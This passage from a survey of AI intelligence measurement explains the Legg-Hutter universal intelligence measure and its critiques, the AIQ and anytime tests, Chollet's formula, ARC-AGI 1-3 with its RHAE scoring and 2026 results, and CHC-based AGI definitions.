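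Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. They take AIXI as defined for some ordinary reference machine and note its first action, say "left". They then define an environment in which going left leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If a weighting gives this environment 99.9% of the total and shares the remaining 0.1% among all the others as before, it still counts as universal because every environment has some weight. Under this weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right and then does nothing useful scores at least 0.999.

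In the other direction, Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some weighting puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that the intelligence score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also showed that, over the full set of environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Wherever two agents first behave differently, someone can define an environment that rewards one choice and penalizes the other. The ranking of two agents can therefore change with the weights given to the environments.

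It is hard to rule out these seemingly absurd weightings by requiring a simple, natural machine, because "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to average over all machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but no such stable average exists. One could instead require the new machine to have a short translator to and from an accepted one, but someone would still have to choose the accepted machine. However, the proof does not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would greatly change how real agents rank, and only experiments can determine whether it would.

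### Other obstacles to a usable test

Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and the agent can interact with each environment forever.

The weights also put too much emphasis on the simplest environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. Many of these would be useless, such as an environment that always gives the same reward whatever the agent does. A highly intelligent agent that was careless in simple environments would score poorly.

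The researcher Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out the simplest environments, which makes the choice of machine matter less. But weak agents then have no environments they can handle, and complex environments take much longer to learn. Some complex environments may also be easy in practice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one that is trivial unless the agent takes a particular sequence of actions. If the sequence has ten steps with two options each, an agent acting at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the complicated part.

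Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but objects to the appeal to Occam's razor. The number series shows why the principle is attractive, but not that doing well in a 3-bit environment is worth twice as much as doing well in a 4-bit one.

### Sampling environments at random

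*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a test that runs on an ordinary computer, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test draws programs at random instead of summing over all environments, lets the agent interact with each program and averages the rewards.

The programs are in BF, a language with only eight commands, in which any string of commands is valid. The test builds each program one random symbol at a time until it draws an end marker. Long programs are therefore rare, in the proportion that the weighting requires, so the test can use a plain average without calculating any complexities. It discards programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. It also runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random behavior scores zero on average.

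Legg and Veness compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. One was the random agent, and another tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action leads to in each situation and updates it after every move. The last was MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI.

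When each run lasted 100,000 moves, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, with the random agent lowest, the Q-learning versions in between, and MC-AIXI highest. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, because its more complicated model of the world takes longer to learn. Which agent scores highest can therefore depend on the length of the test as well as on the reference machine.

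Legg and Veness also varied the reference machine a little, such as by changing the number of symbols it uses or the order in which it outputs the observation and the reward. The ranking stayed much the same. This is encouraging evidence of a kind that Leike and Hutter's proof cannot provide, but all these machines were closely related to BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have one data point. They also judged the test by whether it gave the expected order, which works for agents whose relative strength is already known but is hard to do for a new system whose ranking is in dispute.

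### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took a different approach. Hernández-Orallo had already helped create the C-test in the late 1990s, which asks people to continue letter series whose complexity has been calculated. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two series. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But other researchers then showed that quite simple programs could do well on IQ tests, so a high score on such questions was weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. The C-test was also passive, since nothing the test-taker did could change what came next.

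The newer design, the anytime intelligence test, uses interactive environments and can be stopped at any time to give a provisional score. Its environments must always let the agent's actions affect its reward. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random behavior must earn zero on average. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its slowest response time.

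The test begins with the simplest environments and allows only a microsecond for each. After each environment, it sets the next level of complexity with this rule:

new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward ÷ 2)

An agent at complexity 8 that averages a reward of 0.5 moves up to 10, and one that averages −0.5 drops to 6. The time limit grows by half with each environment and passes one second after about 35 environments, only a few seconds into the test. A person is too slow to act in the early environments and scores zero on them. These zeros lower the average, but by less as the test goes on.

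Much of the design is meant to prevent cheating. An agent might fail on purpose to return to easy environments, but the negative reward it takes to get there counts in the final average. It might also act at random until it got lucky and then stop, so the scoring rule counts fewer moves when an agent sits idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of the allotted time and then does nothing, only its first five moves count.

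### Twenty people and a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to people and to a machine. They dropped the adaptive part and used seven environments, each a small map of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the map in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player moved from cell to cell and had to work out which character was Good and how to stay near it. The human players saw neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have revealed which character was Evil.

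The human players were 20 students and staff from a university department. The machine used standard Q-learning, a few lines of arithmetic that are clearly not a general intelligence. The people earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments, while the people had no practice. A full test also had only 350 moves, and 20 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. But even if people had scored slightly higher, the test would have failed to show the enormous gap in ability between people and Q-learning outside it.

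Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the choice of environments. Random sampling mostly produces very simple patterns and leaves out what people are good at, such as building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others who respond to them. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

The result could also mean that the test was right and people are less universal than they think. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory input. A strict believer in the formula could accept this conclusion, but most people who want to know whether a machine has general intelligence would reject it and change the environments until people scored well above Q-learning. That seems reasonable, though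 it makes human ability the standard again, which a universal measure was supposed to avoid.

### The formula and generated games since 2025

Recent work uses the formula more as a definition than as a test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a hypothetical scale that includes both AGI and artificial superintelligence, a system with superhuman abilities at virtually everything people do. The paper argues that because the scale is continuous, no exact threshold is needed. Even this use depends on the choice of reference machine. If the machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment like Leike and Hutter's, where the first action determines all later reward, no possible agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999.

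*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) studies the energy that intelligence requires. It starts from the same formula, calls it "practically uncomputable", and replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks. This makes the score easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) also brings back the C-test, in an "LLM-referenced" form for large language models.

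The idea of drawing new environments from a generator has a more practical use in games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced gg-bench, in which a language model invents games and writes their code. For each game, a separate program learns by playing against itself. The model under test receives the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and its score is the share of games it wins against that program.

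GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of the time, while models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 31–36%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between the two groups suggests that winning the games takes some reasoning.

Unlike a fixed list of tasks, a generator can produce new games whenever the old ones become too familiar. A game with rules, an opponent and a way to win is also closer to what people mean by a problem than a random BF program is. However, the test now depends on the choice of language model, as earlier tests depended on the choice of reference machine, because the model determines which kinds of games are common and which are missing. Since players also get the rules in advance, gg-bench mainly tests how well they reason with known rules, not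 whether they can discover unknown ones.

*AI GameStore* (2026) instead proposes an open-ended evaluation based on human games, the small part of all possible environments that people find worth playing. ARC-AGI-3 also narrows the range, using handmade games whose rules the player has to discover.

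## The ARC-AGI tests of learning efficiency

The best-known tests of how efficiently a system learns are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. The paper argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by giving the program an enormous amount of practice. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

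Chollet wanted to measure a system's skill relative to the knowledge and practice it needed to acquire that skill. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at a new task, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. He also rejected the goal of testing systems in every possible environment. He argued that human intelligence is itself specialized, so a test should state its range of tasks and compare machines with people within that range. The universal test that failed to distinguish 20 people from a short Q-learning program is a fair illustration of his point.

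### Chollet's formula

In slightly simplified form, Chollet's definition is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the task × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The average covers only tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill. The full version also averages over the courses of training that could bring the system to that level.

- The value is a weight that the tester chooses, according to how much skill at the task matters.
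- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training doesn't give away. Take the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. If it also solves the test, the difficulty is zero.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns. If the system fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time it comes along, so slow learners pile up more experience.

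Suppose two systems each start with 0.2 of the solution to a task whose value is 1 and whose difficulty is 0.5. The fast learner gets the rest from 0.8 units of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner has to see the same things over and over, so it uses 3.8 units and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. Both end up equally skilled, but the fast learner counts as four times as intelligent on this task. If their training had already contained the solution, the difficulty would be zero, so both scores would be zero too.

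Chollet measures all these quantities by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do for the complexity of environments. His formula also can't be calculated exactly and needs a reference machine, so his tests follow the reasoning behind the formula without calculating it. They use new tasks, which keeps the difficulty high, and offer only a little experience of each. They also try to ensure that the only useful knowledge is what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of ideas that people are born with or acquire very early. Examples are that objects persist and can collide, that some things act on purpose, and that one shape can be inside another.

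### Puzzles on colored grids

Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the paper. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.) Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. A very easy task of this kind, made up for illustration and with digits for colors, might look like this:

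```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
0 2 0      0 0 0       4 0 0      0 0 0       3 0 5      ? ? ?
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0       0 0 7  ->  0 0 0       3 0 0  ->  ? ? ?
0 0 0      0 2 0       0 0 0      4 0 7       0 0 0      ? ? ?
```

After the first example, the rule could be "turn the grid upside down". The second example rules that out, because the 7 would have stayed in the middle row. The colored cells seem to fall to the bottom. The test has two colored cells in the same column, which neither example shows. A person who thinks of them as solid objects will stack them, giving 0 0 0 in the top row, 3 0 0 in the middle and 3 0 5 at the bottom.

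Every task has its own rule, so remembering earlier tasks should not help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol means within that one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and an annual contest called the ARC Prize.

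These are the main scores on the two sets of puzzles:

| Date | Test | System | Tasks used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | Private | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest result | Private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | Semi-private | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | Private | 24% |
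| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 with software from Poetiq | Public | 75% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | Private | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner tried combinations of basic, hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples, which involved almost no learning. The big advance of 2024 was test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on the examples of each puzzle before answering.

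Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved only about 5% of the tasks. Pretraining on more text had hardly raised scores, but they rose sharply with o3, one of the first models that reasoned at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this as evidence that the test measured something real, and holds that no other benchmark showed the change so clearly at the time. Chollet still said that o3 was not AGI, since it failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

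AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 in less than two years. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, puts the winner's computing cost at $0.20 per task. Companies with access to the largest models could spend more. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), an article in The Decoder, reports that the startup Poetiq scored 75% for under $8 per task.

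A year later the contest entries had caught up. The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the news site Paktechstan, reports the main figures. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% on the private tasks, and four teams passed the contest's goal of 85%. One model with only 76 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, scored 35.69% on the separate tasks used for the public leaderboard. It was trained from scratch rather than built on a language model.

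*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry, which reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an openly available language model each wrote small programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples. A further step checked and revised their answers. Frieder found that no single ingredient explains the score.

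It isn't clear how much of this progress reflects the learning ability that Chollet wanted to measure. The team that won in 2025 trained its model on large numbers of artificial puzzles in the same style, which can raise scores without improving the ability to learn. The model had already trained on the format of the private tasks, though not on their rules, and a developer who generates enough puzzles will cover most of the rules as well. The foundation believes that the leading companies' models were also trained on ARC-like data, and it responded by changing the kind of task.

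### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small, handmade video games. Players get no explanation of the rules, the controls or the goal. In its prompt, a language model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to send its moves.

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors, sometimes as a short animation. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. With 4,096 cells to click on, trying everything is rarely practical. Nothing moves while the player thinks, because the foundation wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

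The foundation says that the games test four abilities. The player has to explore, because it gets information only by acting. It also has to build a model of how the game works from what it sees, work out what the goal is, and plan and carry out a way to reach it. The grid puzzles mainly tested model-building, since they supplied all the evidence at the start and made the goal obvious.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who got through a level without understanding it tends to get stuck. As in the grid puzzles, Core Knowledge is the only prior knowledge that should help. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as flowers and keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They gave each game a four-character code like "ls20" and kept its working title secret, because a title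 could give away the idea.

The foundation set up its own game studio, and the games had to pass several checks before they could go into the benchmark.

The novelty check compares games by the length of the programs that solve them. Two games are too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. For example, if two games each have a 100-line solution and a single program of 100 lines or fewer can win both, they share most of their logic. The measure resembles Kolmogorov complexity, but it uses the programs the designers have rather than the shortest possible ones. The check therefore depends on how well the designers write those programs. It also compares new games only with one another, so the designers rely on judgment to decide whether a game is too similar to older video games.

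The random-play checks detect games that a player could win by luck. In one check, software makes up to a million random moves and must not solve any level after the tutorial. Another tool maps the positions a player can reach and calculates the chance that random moves will win. The limit is 1 in 10,000 per level. The first level of ls20 exceeds it, at 1 in 355, but the designers accept some lucky wins on tutorial levels.

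People also had to be able to finish every game on their first try. The 135 games that passed form three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Shows people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Tests commercial models over the internet, with some risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | Decides the annual contest |

The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the public ones and use many mechanics that the public ones don't. There are more than four private games for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, which gave developers plenty to train on. The foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

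### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions a system and a person each take on their first time playing the game. The foundation adapted the idea from robot navigation, where a common measure combines whether a robot reaches its destination with how direct its path was.

The calculation starts with a single level. Divide the human number of actions by the system's number, then square the result:

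level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human action count is roughly that of the median person who completed the level. If it is 10 and the system takes 100 actions, the level score is (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. The ratio is squared because a plain ratio would give slow learners rather high scores. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% instead of 50%.

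Each game's score is then the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15, so the tutorial counts for a fifteenth of the game's score and the last level for a third. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

Suppose a system completes four of five levels. It takes as many actions as a human on the first two, twice as many on the third and four times as many on the fourth.

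| Level | Human actions ÷ AI actions | Squared | Weight | Weight × square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4 |

The game score is 4/15, or 26.7%. The system completed 80% of the levels, but it finished the harder ones slowly and missed the most valuable one. If it had played level 4 as efficiently as a person, its score would have been 7.75/15, or 51.7%.

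One cap limits the credit for any single level. Without it, a system that found a two-action shortcut on a level that takes people 20 actions would score (20 ÷ 2)² = 100, or 10,000%, on that level, which would outweigh its results on the other levels. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so the system in the example above could score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it played the first four levels.

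The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the first cap. The text limits a level score to 115%, but the printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The difference doesn't affect weak systems, but it can matter near the top, because extra credit on some levels makes up for slow play on others. Suppose a system completes all five levels, reaching the cap on the first four and taking twice the human number of actions on the last. It scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 85% with the cap in the text, and (10 × 1.3225 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 96.5% with the printed formula. The paper's scoring rules also assume five levels, although its design rules call for at least six. With six levels, the weights add up to 21.

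To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This barely affects the score for that level, since finishing it with five times as many actions would earn only (1/5)² = 4%, and the foundation therefore considers the effect on scores negligible. But the levels come in order, so a system stopped on level 2 also can't attempt levels 3 to 5, which make up 80% of the score. The hypothetical office system that needs 500 moves where a person needs 50 would score nothing, because the test would stop it after 250.

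### Why the test counts actions and not seconds

SPEC and MLPerf measure time because their users care about it. In a test of learning, time would mostly reflect the hardware. A model running on a chip twice as fast would finish in half the time but need just as many observations to learn, and a person's time would include moving a hand to the keyboard.

The number of actions is closer to the experience term in Chollet's formula, since each action brings one new observation. Someone who works out a rule after five observations has learned it from less evidence than someone who needs fifty, however long each spent thinking. Counting actions also penalizes brute force. In an early contest on a few preview games in 2025, the two best entries mostly tried as many moves as they could. The winner, from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and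 scored 12.58%. The foundation also argues that actions are a proxy for risk, because each one can break something or waste energy in the real world.

The drawback of this choice is that the score doesn't measure how much reasoning a system needs. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't count as actions, so a system could consider thousands of possible rules between two moves and score as well as a person who saw the answer at once. The foundation does publish the cost of each run next to the score.

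The score also leaves out priors, the other term in the denominator of Chollet's formula. A language model has trained on text about thousands of games before it starts. The designers try to make that knowledge useless, but they do not measure how much of it a system has. The adults in the human comparison group have played games too, so both sides start with more than Core Knowledge.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

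When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The next models scored lower, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of these two models on the public games, along with their written reasoning. AI coding tools compared each run with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

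The models' most common failure was identifying what an action did without turning it into a rule they could use. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen. By its fourth move, Opus had identified that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined the two observations, and it scored zero.

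The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout. The models' extra knowledge was a handicap here, which suggests that the designers had largely managed to make it useless.

Sometimes a model completed a level for the wrong reason. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could still be completed this way, but the second level requires the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets, never recovered, and scored 2.04% for the game. The low weight on first levels is meant to discount this sort of success.

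The two models scored almost equally badly, but for nearly opposite reasons. Opus settled on a theory early and stuck to it, while GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, without committing to any. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, Opus identified the mirroring within four moves and finished the first level. GPT-5.5 also identified it, but then moved on to theories that the game resembled Tetris, Frogger or the Tower of Hanoi.

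For this comparison, ARC Prize ran GPT-5.5 in a special mode that drew out more explanation, because ordinary runs did not return its reasoning. The model may have played differently in that mode. A model's written reasoning also does not always reflect what caused its moves. Still, given the replays, an inability to read the screen is unlikely to explain the near-zero scores.

### From under 1% to 81% in nine months

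All scores in the next table come from the semi-private games, played through the foundation's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only its own notes.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

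*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the July figure, and the December figures come from Faisal. Models score much higher with harnesses that preserve more of their reasoning between moves, up to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols. Its notes recorded where things were, what each control did, and the exact order of the next moves. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1. Opus 4.7 had failed to do this with the bucket and the paint. The amount of reasoning also affected Astra's score, but more reasoning did not always raise it. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at its low setting, and 35.2%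 with reasoning switched off.

In a run with the more generous harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human action efficiency on games it had never seen, averaged over the private sets. With that harness, Astra matched human action efficiency on the semi-private games.

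ARC Prize says that before the launch, it expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because an AI might solve a game but would need many more actions to explore it. Brute-force programs do behave like that. The leading models instead tend to either fail a game or, once they understand how it works, play it about as efficiently as people.

This makes the efficiency part of the score less informative than its designers had hoped. If a model either understands a level and plays it at human efficiency or fails it completely, RHAE is close to the weighted share of levels completed, which a much simpler formula would give. The caps also hide differences among the most efficient systems. A system reaches the limit for a level by using 13% fewer actions than the human number, so one that uses half as many gets no extra credit. The foundation had to look at the action counts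 themselves to find that Astra used about half. Still, counting actions made it possible to check the prediction. With a completion score alone, someone could still argue that Astra had won by trying everything.

The contest has a different purpose from the leaderboard. Entrants may design their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, but they must run them offline on modest hardware and publish how the systems work. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which had also won the preview contest, came first in December with 72.56%. No one won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

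Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. It tested ideas in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. It did not train on the test games. Its score was about 150 times the best leaderboard score in March. The comparison favors the entry, though, because its designer knew what kind of game to expect. The foundation's leaderboard is supposed to discount such preparation, because a score that depends on it partly reflects the designer's intelligence.

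ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it is already preparing ARC-AGI-4 to succeed ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. A new employee may instead have to deal with colleagues who change their minds and a goal that nobody has fully settled. The games also deliberately leave out language and acquired knowledge, and most people finish each one in a few minutes, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a system can follow a conversation or remember what happened last week.

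## Testing human mental abilities one by one

Psychologists have long tested people's language, knowledge and long-term memory, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test. Two recent proposals adapt psychologists' methods to AI. *A Definition of AGI* combines scores on ten human abilities into one percentage. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare a system with people on ten faculties and report each result separately.

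### How psychologists separate abilities

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the g factor, a single general ability. Later researchers looked for more specific abilities using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores.

Suppose 1,000 people take two vocabulary tests and two tests in which they rotate shapes in their heads. The two vocabulary scores are closely related, as are the two rotation scores, but vocabulary scores are only loosely related to rotation scores. Factor analysis would then suggest a verbal ability and a spatial ability, with a weaker general factor behind both.

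The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of more than a century of such studies into a hierarchy. The g factor is at the top, a handful of broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning are at the bottom. The publishers of almost all major intelligence tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

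### The AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities for machines and made each one worth 10 points out of 100. A system that earns all 100 counts as AGI. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
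| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability for several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a sealed can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
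| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The two memory abilities, storage and retrieval, are easy to confuse. Storage means retaining something new, such as the ending of a novel that the user shared yesterday. Retrieval means recalling knowledge the system already has, quickly and without making things up. One retrieval question is what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Both models could produce ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding false statements.

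Unlike SPEC CPU or ARC-AGI-3, this test has no fixed set of items, which makes it harder for a system to score well by memorizing one set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples and sometimes name a public benchmark with a minimum score, and the tester decides whether the system can do the task. They consider passing a named benchmark necessary but usually not sufficient, since a developer may have trained the system on it. Two testers can come to different totals, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

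Many of the points are all or nothing. To get the 2 points for common sense, a system must exceed 85% on one public benchmark and 80% on another. For the 2 science points, it needs top marks in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The social science and history points have similar requirements. Most well-educated adults probably couldn't get top marks in that many exams without studying. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than having a college degree.

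Latency affects the AGI score mainly through the speed ability, although it also matters in other tests. For example, the voice test requires conversation without long delays, and the fluency tests measure how quickly a system comes up with ideas. Speed consists of ten tests worth 1 point each, including reading speed, reaction time and simple arithmetic. Both models earned points for reading, writing and calculating quickly but none for the other seven tests, most of which involve images, sound or a mouse. A faster chip could therefore raise a system's AGI score even if the model stayed the same, but only slightly, because most of the 100 points do not depend on latency. Without speed, GPT-5 gets 54 of the remaining 90 points, or 60%.

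The project's website shows scores for only these two models, and some of GPT-5's scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. For example, its score of 7 for on-the-spot reasoning covers abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, on which AI systems have improved greatly since 2025.

The score of zero for long-term storage matters more for the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover a weakness. A developer can paste an entire project into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, so that it appears to remember earlier work. A search engine can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds create an illusion of generality, and that pasting in old material is expensive and stops working once a job involves weeks of accumulated context. But an employer may not care whether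 an assistant remembers last week's meeting or looks it up. The criticism is strongest for jobs where looking things up fails, for example because nobody knew at the time what would later be worth writing down.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but they divide the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching strategy). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties.

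Mathematics, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, is not a faculty on this list, and factual knowledge is only one part of memory. Metacognition is a separate faculty on the list but is not among the ten CHC-based abilities. Social understanding is also a full faculty here, while in *A Definition of AGI* the test of whether a system can work out what other people know or believe is worth 2 points. A model that knows a great deal but can't tell when it is wrong would therefore look better under the Hendrycks system.

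Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed for every faculty, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Speed is not itself one of the faculties DeepMind lists, because it depends partly on hardware and the network.

Their procedure has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate the faculty as far as possible. An outside party should audit the tasks and the results.
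2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults with at least a high-school education.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

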